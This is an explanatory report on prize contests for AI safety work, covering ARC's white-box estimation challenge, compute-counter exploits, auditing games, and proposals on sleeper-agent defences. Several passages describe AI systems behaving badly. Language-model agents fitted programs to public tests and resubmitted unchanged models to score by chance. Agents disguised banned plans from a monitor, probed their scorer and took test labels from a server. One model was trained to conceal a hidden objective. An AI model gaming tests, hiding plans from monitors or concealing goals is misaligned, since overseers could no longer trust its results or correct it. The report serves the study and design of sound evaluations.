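Trained networks are also the ones that matter for safety, and one contestant asked ARC to add a leaderboard for them. ARC's researchers agreed that trained networks are the real goal, but replied that training adds structure to a random network without removing its messiness. They think a method that can't handle random networks is unlikely to work on trained ones. They plan to solve the random case first, then adapt the method to each step of training. If the random case is impossible, they would rather find out early and give up.

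Another contestant expected the errors in trained networks to have much more structure than random noise. ARC's researchers describe their plan as a judgement call, based mainly on examples where it seems to hold, the lack of convincing counterexamples, and philosophical argument. Their reply gives a good reason to study random networks first, but the contest can't test whether the winning methods will carry over to trained ones.

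The organisers also had a practical reason to avoid trained test networks. If they published a recipe for producing them, entrants could use it to make a huge number of their own and train a program to predict the answers. ARC's researchers think such a program would be hard to beat with the kind of method they want. Detectors in TrojAI gained a similar advantage when they learned how NIST made its backdoored models.

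### Drawing new test cases

Everyone knows the process that generates this challenge's hidden cases, whereas in most contests an entrant who gets hold of the hidden cases can cheat. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) also supplied 1,000 networks with their reference answers. A contestant called keenanpepper generated about 500,000 more and published them. The rules allow entrants to train on any of this data.

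None of it reveals the answers that decide the prizes. After each phase, the organisers generate new networks and run each team's chosen entries on them. The networks' random weights are all determined by a number called the seed, which is kept private. Stored answers, like those in the program that won the PetFinder.my contest, would therefore not help.

The organisers still have to keep the seed secret until entries close, because anyone who knew it could recreate the test networks and calculate the answers in advance. The rules ban attempts to read it. Choosing the seed after the deadline, perhaps from a public lottery draw, would be safer because no entrant could learn it before submitting.

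The contest still has a public leaderboard, which entrants can overfit. In Phase 1, AIcrowd ran every entry on 50 public networks and 50 private ones. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner pointed out an entry that used exactly the same number of operations on every private network but varying numbers on the public ones, which was very unlikely to happen by chance. The organisers replied that they used the private networks to look for such differences, and that only the new networks would count towards prizes.

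The leaderboard's 50 networks may also have been unusually easy. In an analysis by keenanpepper, only about 1 in 500 random selections from the public collection had an average error as low as theirs. Scores will therefore probably be somewhat worse on the new networks, even for contestants who haven't overfitted.

Drawing test cases at random also avoids the small test sets that made some of TrojAI's scores uncertain. ARC's organisers can first see how close the leading entries are, then draw enough networks to separate them. If two entries are still nearly tied, AIcrowd will draw more.

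### Phases, prizes and rule changes

The organisers used the warm-up round to find faults in their software, and changed the networks at the start of each later phase.

| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened (2026) | 28 May | 18 June | August |
| Neurons per layer | 256 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| Operations allowed per network | 68 billion | 272 billion | 2.2 trillion |
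| Prizes for the three best scores | None | $25,000, $10,000, $5,000 | $50,000, $20,000, $10,000 |
| Prize for the best algorithmic contribution | None | $10,000 | $20,000 |

ARC made the Phase 1 networks deeper because its own methods work poorly on deep networks and so had the most room for improvement there. The best entries relied mostly on sampling. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the organisers then made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower so that methods like ARC's would be more competitive.

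This is a sensible way to get more work on the methods ARC wants, but it limits what the results can show. If white-box methods win Phase 2, one reason will be that the organisers chose networks that suit them. The contestant jamesrahenry compared a simple white-box method with plain sampling on networks of many shapes. The two methods were about equal on networks the size of those in Phase 1. With 1,024 neurons per layer, the white-box method stayed ahead until the network had at least 48 layers, three times as many as in Phase 2.

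ARC awards the prize for algorithmic contribution at its discretion, because the score can't show whether an entry contains a useful idea. The Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) favour methods that analyse the weights over those that depend on heavy sampling or finely tuned constants. ARC will probably start with the write-ups of the highest-scoring entries and look for new ideas that clearly improved the score.

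Phase 2 entries close on 17 October 2026.

### Attacks on the compute counter

Since knowing old test cases helps so little, the software that measures computation is an easier target for cheating. Entrants do their arithmetic through a library called flopscope, which counts the operations. A program that did more arithmetic than flopscope counted could take more samples and score higher without a better method.

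The Alignment Research Center warned from the start that entrants could hack the counter, for example by changing the counts it holds in memory. It said such tricks would be "very unambiguously hacking once pointed out" and held entrants responsible for avoiding them, on penalty of disqualification, even if a language model had written the code.

On the grading servers, an entry's code sends requests to a separate process, which does the counted arithmetic and keeps the total. In Phase 1, entrants could also compute outside flopscope, and AIcrowd counted the time against them at an unfavourable rate. But running time only approximates the amount of arithmetic, and it depends on the machine.

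AIcrowd banned computation outside flopscope in Phase 2. An entry may contain only Python code and data files, and the code may do little more than decide which flopscope operations to call. If this takes more than 0.4 seconds for a network, AIcrowd replaces the entry's estimates for that network with zeros. The rules also ban compiled code, parallel threads, and computing while flopscope processes a request. Automated checks examine every entry, AI agents may help investigate suspicious ones, and a person reviews the cases that remain. This review can continue after an entry appears on the leaderboard.

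These rules deal with deliberate tampering, but an entrant can also benefit from an accidental error in the counter. The contestant mliston found that, for one unusual form of matrix multiplication, flopscope counted the multiplications but not the additions. This roughly doubled the number of samples a program could use within the compute limit. mliston's best public score depended on the error, but the contestant reported it to the organisers and did not choose that entry for the final scoring.

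AIcrowd asks entrants to report such faults rather than use them, and says useful feedback may earn a community prize, typically between $500 and $5,000. This gives entrants some reason to report faults, but someone willing to hide one could gain more by using it to win the $50,000 first prize.

The organisers have corrected flopscope several times and rescored the affected entries. They plan another correction before Phase 2 closes. AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026) says the organisers will use one fixed version for the final scoring and publish the details. Correcting a known error is fairer than leaving it, but contestants who tuned their programs to the old FLOP counts can fall in the rankings through no fault of their own.

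METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that AI agents had tried to learn how their scorer worked while they were being evaluated. This is a strong reason to isolate scoring systems from the programs they score.

### Results so far

The organisers do not appear to have announced official results for Phase 1. In the fullest account, *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, jamesrahenry (2026) summarised the other contestants' write-ups with help from a language model. Its figures are unofficial, and the scores come from the public networks.

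Two entries held a large lead for most of the last part of Phase 1. Plain sampling would have needed hundreds of times the budget to match their accuracy, and no published method could explain it. Both entries disappeared when the organisers rescored the leaderboard, and one of the contestants reappeared in 32nd place with an ordinary entry. The organisers have not explained the removals, so it isn't clear whether the two programs exploited a fault in the counter or did something else.

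An entry by ednacob then took first place with a score of 1.8 × 10⁻⁸. Plain sampling scores about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 35 times worse. The contestant has not published the method.

The best published methods choose their inputs more carefully than random sampling does. Scaling an input scales every activation in these networks by the same factor, so a program can account for the inputs' lengths exactly and sample only their directions. At least four teams used the same set of 66,048 evenly spread directions, arranged in opposite pairs. Kellen Heraty calculated that this set's expected squared error is about a third lower than that of the same number of random directions in opposite pairs. Heraty also gave a proof that, for an idealised, infinitely wide network, no other fixed set of that size could do noticeably better unless some of its directions had negative weight.

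Before the multiplier is applied, ednacob's squared error is about a fifth of these teams'. If that advantage remains on the new networks, the method must do something that a fixed set of directions cannot, such as adjusting to each network's weights.

Pure white-box methods did much worse in Phase 1. *A technique census of Phase 1* reports that tracking skewness, as ARC's method does, reduced the error 46-fold in 4-layer networks but only 1.3-fold in 32-layer ones. Team Puffi found a way to track departures from a bell curve with less computation, and cut the error of ARC's method by 77 per cent. The remaining error was still about eight times that of sampling along the evenly spread directions.

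White-box calculations worked better as a supplement to sampling. In another entry, Team Puffi calculated the activations partway through the network and used their difference from the sampled ones to correct the final estimate. This reduced the squared error by about 18 per cent. An early Phase 2 entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), also combines the two approaches, giving the white-box estimate three times the weight of the sampled one.

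### Entries written by language models

The organisers encourage entrants to use language models as much as they like, provided they disclose it. ARC had come to think that repeatedly improving a score might lead to progress on some of its main research problems, and wanted to see how much progress language models could make this way. Proposals to test automated safety researchers on hidden problems depend on a similar idea.

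Many entrants took up the offer. Andrei Bulzan, who wrote an 82-page report on a competitive entry, used billions of tokens of model output and edited none of the code by hand. Another entrant, keenanpepper, listed Claude Opus 5 as a co-author. Language models thus helped produce entries that beat plain sampling, but nobody has measured how much of the improvement came from them.

The models also cheated, in one case by fitting a program to the public test networks. A contestant called violeta, who was using GPT-5.5, discovered this after noticing a sudden improvement in score and asking a second model to check the work. The new networks used in the final scoring would have exposed the problem, but by then violeta could have wasted weeks on a worthless entry. Entrants who rely on AI agents therefore need private tests of their own.

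Other mistakes were harder to notice. The program by keenanpepper learned its estimates from the 500,000 generated networks, and its main component took up 61 per cent of the computation. After about ninety experiments, it turned out that removing this component hardly changed the estimates. The entry scored about three times worse than plain sampling. This suggests that large amounts of training data do not easily replace a good method, at least for random networks.

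Bulzan suspects that so many teams arrived at similar methods because they were asking similar models. If so, the contest has tested fewer separate ideas than it has entries. A sponsor pays for a contest partly to get approaches it would not have thought of, and it would get fewer of them if most entrants let the same few models choose their approach.

ARC also wants to understand the winning methods, but said at the outset that it didn't know whether it could learn general lessons from code written mainly by language models. For the contribution prize, it asks entrants to label any model-written explanation they have not checked, and it may skip entries that confidently make doubtful claims.

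Most of the high scorers have not published an explanation of their methods. One contestant looked at 1,405 scored entries and found that 864 had beaten their own, nearly all without a write-up. The score prizes discourage write-ups, since a team that publishes its method before the deadline helps its rivals. To collect a prize, the winners must release their code under an open-source licence, so ARC will be able to study it. But the rules for the score prizes do not require the winners to understand their own programs, so ARC may have to work out for itself why the best one works.

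## Proposals for larger safety prizes

ARC's contest offers $150,000 in main prizes over its two scored phases, three times as much as either the Trojan Detection Challenge or Aletheia's Quest. Several organisations have proposed spending far more on similar problems. Their plans include red teams, arenas and "challenges", none of which requires a hidden test set.

### Plans from IFP, ARIA and DARPA

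The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, proposes the largest budget. It wants the US government to spend $250 million on a pilot programme against AI sleeper agents, meaning models with backdoors. Red teams would test whether they could tamper with the training of leading AI companies' models, while blue teams would assess existing defences and look for gaps. IFP thinks TrojAI tackles the right problem, but on too small a scale and without enough coordination with those companies.

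A new AI Security Office would send about 80 per cent of the work to outside organisations, through flexible contracts and prize challenges. IFP would judge the pilot by the quality of its analyses, how well the data poisoning worked, and the value of a planned exercise. The office could still add a hidden test with fairly little extra work, because its red teams would already be producing poisoned models. It could set some aside and run every blue team's detector on them.

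A plan from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is closer to a prize contest. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026) describes a planned Arena with multi-million-pound prize funds, open to entrants from any country. Entrants would build AI agents that negotiate and share information on people's behalf. For example, an agent might let a researcher check one fact in a patient's health record without handing over the record. In each live challenge, several agents would receive tasks and security policies and interact with one another. The organisers would score them on both completing their tasks and following their policies. Red-team agents would try only to make the other agents break their policies.

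The Arena would also have benchmarks that anyone could download, so entrants could tune their agents to them. The live challenges would be harder to prepare for, because an entrant wouldn't know what the other agents would do. But the opponents would change, so a higher score might mean only that they had become weaker. ARIA plans to enter a baseline agent and a baseline red team. If it kept their design secret and unchanged, results against them would be comparable from one season to the next.

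DARPA's 2026 report *AI Forge* lists fifteen research challenges on interpreting AI systems, controlling them and protecting them from attack, and invites university teams to propose projects. The programme gives researchers access to powerful models and computing, but the report offers no prize and no common test. Two of the challenges could help a later contest organiser. One is how to design evaluations that an AI agent can't game by recognising that it is being tested. The other is how to make robustness benchmarks reliable enough to support decisions about deployment.

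In *Federal Prize Competitions*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Crawford and Wulkan (2021) urge US agencies to run more contests on AI safety and security. One example they give is HackML, a 2020 student contest with $2,250 in prizes, whose organisers gave entrants a backdoored model to repair. They also suggest letting entrants look for flaws in a copy of a government AI system.

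| Proposal | How it would pay | What entrants would face | Hidden test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP pilot | Contracts and prize challenges, within $250 million | Tampering with AI training | Not specified |
| ARIA benchmarks | Quarterly and seasonal prizes across the Arena | Tests anyone can download | No |
| ARIA live challenges | Quarterly and seasonal prizes across the Arena | Other entrants' agents | Unknown opponents only |
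| DARPA AI Forge | Support for university projects | Fifteen research topics | No |
| Crawford and Wulkan | Federal prizes | Backdoored models or copies of government systems | Not specified |

These plans include little about training data. ARIA mentions possible limits on computing power and model types, but these would still let entrants train on any data.

### Blind auditing games

In a blind auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden fault, and other groups try to find it without being told what it is. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran such a game with four teams of researchers and described it in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025).

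The fault concerned reward models, programs that imitate human judgement to score a chatbot's answers during training. The red team invented 52 biases that reward models might have, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate. It taught a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models have all 52, and trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited biases it had not practised exploiting, which suggested that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models. The red team then trained it never to admit this.

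All four teams could investigate the model, and three also had a sample of its training data. After a period of open investigation, each team received one example of the odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. The three teams with training data succeeded because they found the few documents that described the biases, while the team without the data failed. This is weak evidence that the data made the difference, because if access had been irrelevant, the single failure would still have fallen on that team one time in four.

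The quickest success took one researcher 90 minutes. The team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features that people can interpret. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data for text with a similar meaning located the same documents just as well.

To turn this game into a prize contest, an organiser would need many more models, because one model gives each team only a pass or a fail. AuditBench, which AISI drew on for its study of lying models, has 56, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*. A team that diagnosed three-quarters of 56 models correctly would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points, small enough to separate strong entries from weak ones but too large to separate the top two. AuditBench is public, so a contest would need new models, including some without a fault. It would also need several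 groups to build them, since detectors can learn how one organiser makes its models.

Unlike the game, which tested researchers, a contest for tools would have to test programs. Entrants could submit code, which the organiser would run on models the entrants had never seen. To find tools that help human auditors, the organiser could instead give each tool to new auditors and measure how much it helped them, as the MIT contest did with its quizzes.

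Marking would also have to change. Anthropic's red team graded the reports itself. With prize money at stake, graders should not know who wrote each report, and the organiser should write the marking scheme before the reports arrive. The list of biases is easy to mark, but wrong guesses should lose points so that teams don't list hundreds. The explanation of the cause is harder to mark. A team that wrote "the model flatters its users" would be partly right, and the organiser would have to decide in advance how many points to give that answer.

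Finally, the organiser would have to decide which entrants get the training data. Anthropic warns that real models may not have a small set of documents that explains what is wrong with them. If a contest left such documents in the data, it could reward text search. Separate tracks with and without the data would show how much each tool depends on it.

### Automated researchers and their held-out tests

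*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment much like a prize contest, with AI agents as the entrants. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to train ten faults out of small language models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

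Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one processor, and sent the trained model to a separate evaluator, which returned scores on three to five benchmarks. The agents knew the benchmarks' names but never saw the test questions. The rules banned training on benchmark data or on data from a larger or more capable model. A monitor, also based on Claude, checked the code before each run.

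The total score was the geometric mean of the improvements on the benchmarks. If a method closed 90 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average would be 60 per cent but the geometric mean would be zero, so an agent couldn't score well while neglecting the hardest benchmark.

Each fault had one additional benchmark as its held-out test. For all ten faults, the method that scored best on the visible benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the held-out one. Some of these tests were less demanding than others. The power-seeking test used new games from the same collection, while the prompt injection test moved to a new setting in which the model used tools. When the agents tuned a method to a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

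For each fault, Chen and colleagues also used the held-out benchmarks to choose one method for further tests, picking the leading method with the best held-out score. Because this selection made the scores less useful as an independent test, they then tested the chosen methods with Petri, a tool in which one AI model tries to provoke another into misbehaving. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every fault.

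In a later trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and got 65 per cent of the way to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. Here the agent optimised the Petri score itself over more than 50 attempts, so the 65 per cent is closer to a leaderboard score than to a final one.

Fresh tests matter more as attempts become easier to make. Each search produced roughly 150 scored methods, and the benchmarks had about 200 questions on average. If 150 methods each had a true score of 50 per cent on a 200-question benchmark, and their errors were unrelated, the luckiest would score about 59 per cent.

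Some agents tried to exploit this. A second monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, agents wrote training data that copied a benchmark's format or disguised a banned plan from the reviewer. Of the flagged methods, only resubmissions reached the top three. Anthropic also mentions that Claude has elsewhere taken test labels from a remote server.

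An earlier experiment shows how held-out tests can expose methods that don't transfer. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents had to train a strong model using only a weaker model's guidance. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as it would have if trained on the correct answers. The best method scored 0.97 on the chat tasks the agents had worked on, 0.94 on new mathematics tasks and 0.47 on new coding tasks. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the model worse at coding. Anthropic also tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems and found no statistically significant improvement.

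Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven faults the researchers worked on. But the researchers got one attempt without feedback, while the agents got about 150 attempts with feedback. Agents cost roughly $4 an hour and researchers roughly $150. If agents can produce entries this cheaply, good hidden tests will be scarcer than entries, and a sponsor may get more from paying for the tests.

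### The case for prizes over grants

Unlike a grant, a prize lets the sponsor wait for a result before paying. DARPA offered $1 million in its first Grand Challenge for driverless vehicles but kept the money because no vehicle finished the course. A year later, five vehicles finished, and the first won $2 million.

Crawford and Wulkan counted 814 US federal contests between 2010 and 2020, with about $243 million in prizes. Only 71 of them, worth $21 million, concerned AI. The average prize money per contest was about $300,000, both overall and for AI. IFP's pilot would cost slightly more than the prizes for all 814 contests combined. These figures come from an incomplete government archive and exclude the cost of running the contests. Even so, the prizes amounted to about 0.02 per cent of federal research spending, and Crawford and Wulkan argue that agencies could offer many more without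 straining their budgets.

That shows that prizes are affordable, but not that they achieve more per dollar than grants. Crawford and Wulkan base their claims about benefits on case studies in which the sponsoring agencies reported what they had learned, and they don't compare these with similar grant-funded projects. They regard prizes as an addition to long-term research funding, best suited to early-stage technology that is already testable.

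Prizes make it easier for outsiders to take part, since they can enter without winning a government contract. TrojAI's open leaderboard offered no prize and drew few outsiders, while the Trojan Detection Challenge, which offered prize money, drew entries from 70 teams. The two differed in other ways, so the prize money may not explain all of the difference in participation.

The third advantage is that a contest measures many methods on one scale. When each grant-holder reports results on its own test, a sponsor can't easily tell whose method is better. According to Crawford and Wulkan, NIST's contests on protecting personal data were the first to compare the competing methods directly.

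### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest precedent is DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. Entrants built systems that find and repair security flaws in software without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the contest in *SoK*. They include members of the winning team and the company that organised the contest, so they are not independent, but they had access to the full results and all seven finalists' code.

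Forty-two teams entered, and a semifinal reduced them to seven. In the final, their systems ran for about 143 hours on real open-source programs. The organisers had hidden most of the 63 scored flaws in these programs, writing new flaws modelled on old ones so that a language model could not just recall the answer from its training. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models, or $945,000 for all seven. These budgets did not include the prizes or the cost of building the tests. DARPA spent about $9 million on prizes for the contest's predecessor, the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge.

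The organisers used the early stages to test their rules. In the semifinal, a team could score for repairing a flaw only after supplying an input that triggered the flaw. This penalised teams that were better at repairing flaws than at finding them. In the final, the organisers checked each repair against every team's triggering inputs. They also held three unscored practice rounds on separate software.

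Even with the practice rounds, system failures accounted for most of the differences in score. One program, Wireshark, took up about a terabyte of disk space once compiled, which probably crashed the systems of two leading teams. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system using only standard techniques would have finished in the top three if it had kept running. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to which team had the best method. Safety contest organisers could reduce this problem by including the largest test models in the practice round.

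Another weakness was that automatic scoring accepted bad repairs. After the contest, Zhang and colleagues ran two general-purpose AI repair tools on the same flaws. Of the repairs that passed the automatic checks, security experts rejected 38 per cent of one tool's and 46 per cent of the other's. Some of the rejected repairs stopped the program from crashing but left the underlying flaw in place. The two highest-scoring finalists got 16 and 21 per cent of their repairs wrong.

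The finalists also found 25 real, previously unknown flaws and fixed 12 of them. This is much better evidence than a score on planted flaws, because it shows the systems worked on problems the organisers had not invented. Safety contests will struggle to produce similar evidence. An input that crashes a program proves the flaw exists, but when a detector flags a statement as a lie, someone still has to establish what the model believed.

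Zhang and colleagues suggest that future organisers record more, because the contest's logs were used for live monitoring and often could not show afterwards why a system had failed. They also suggest that organisers enter their own baseline systems and consider adding a track with a small computing budget, because the finalists' systems cost hundreds of dollars per task, which few volunteer software developers could afford.

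### Problems that a program cannot score

The most serious objection is that prizes draw effort towards whatever an organiser can score. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that much alignment research consists of vague tasks whose results are hard to check. They are concerned with research by AI agents, which could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then wrongly believe they had made a system safe. A large prize for a high score could encourage the same mistake.

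Organisers can reply that they should offer prizes only where someone can check the answer, as with planted backdoors. Chen and colleagues chose their ten faults on this basis, and they rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities. Yet the models got worse at following instructions for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points for half of them. Every method passed because the test had only 200 questions, too few to distinguish such a drop from chance. A larger test would have caught some of this damage, but only in abilities that someone had thought to measure.

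ARC's 2022 prize for eliciting latent knowledge had human judges. The problem was how to get an AI system to report what it knows when people can't check. In ARC's example, an AI system guards a diamond that its owner watches on camera. A thief could steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The system might know this, but if it had learned to give answers people would believe, it would report that the diamond was safe.

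Entrants sent written proposals for training a system to answer honestly, and ARC's researchers judged them largely by looking for situations in which the proposals would fail. Someone with a good idea could enter without a working program or much computing power, and the judges could reward a partial insight. But the judging depended on which failures a few experts could think of, and a proposal that passed their review might still have failed in a real system.

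A contest for written proposals can lead to a prize with a hidden test. Crawford and Wulkan suggest proposal contests in fields such as trust and explainability, where measurement is still difficult, followed by money to develop the best ideas. Once a proposal has become a working program, organizers can check it with a hidden test.

### Duplicated work and unpaid entrants

In a contest, many teams do the same work and most get nothing for it. Secrecy makes this worse, because teams can't learn from one another's failures. When Chen and colleagues stopped their five agents from reading each other's results, the agents closed 17.1 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on sycophancy, compared with 23.3 per cent when they could share. The researchers ran each version only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

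Some duplication is useful because teams that work separately on the same problem often succeed on different parts of it. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the finalists together found 22 flaws that a standard automated search had missed, but no single team found more than 16 of them. A sponsor gets this benefit only if it can obtain and combine the methods afterwards. DARPA arranged for the finalists' systems to become open source, and ARIA plans to ask for the same.

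If each of the 19 teams that submitted detectors to Aletheia's Quest had an equal chance at its $50,000 in prize money, each could have expected about $2,600, or less than 18 hours' pay at the rate Chen and colleagues paid their researchers. Two people at EleutherAI spent a month on their entry. Teams with salaries from elsewhere can accept those odds for publicity or experience, but an independent researcher may not be able to.

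Sponsors can reduce the risk by paying in stages. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, DARPA gave each of the seven finalists $750,000 to build its system before they competed for the main prize. ARIA plans to offer computing credits, equipment and grants to smaller teams. Paying in stages is a sensible compromise, but it gives up part of the main advantage of prizes, since the sponsor again pays some teams whose tools don't work.

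### Tests that outsiders cannot check

A hidden test set also conceals the organiser's mistakes, such as the poisoned models that NIST labelled clean in TrojAI. Entrants who see only a score can't tell whether their program or the label was wrong. The problem would be worse for a government programme on sleeper agents, because IFP wants its proposed office to have the power to classify tools and data. A company could then advertise a high score on a test that no independent researcher had seen.

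Organisers can let a few outsiders inspect the test in advance, provided they don't enter the contest or advise a team. ARIA plans an oversight board with members from universities, industry and civil society, though it would decide on changes to the challenges' rules. An organiser could also publish a cryptographic hash of the test set before the contest opens, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters a single item. The hash would later prove that nobody had swapped the questions, though not that the answers were right.

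The best check is to publish the whole test afterwards. Zhang and colleagues needed the AI Cyber Challenge's flaws and full results, which the organisers gave them, to show how many of the flaws standard techniques could find. But a published test can't be reused as a hidden one, so the next contest needs a new test. At the roughly $109 per transcript paid for Aletheia's Quest, a new set of 10,000 transcripts would cost more than $1 million.
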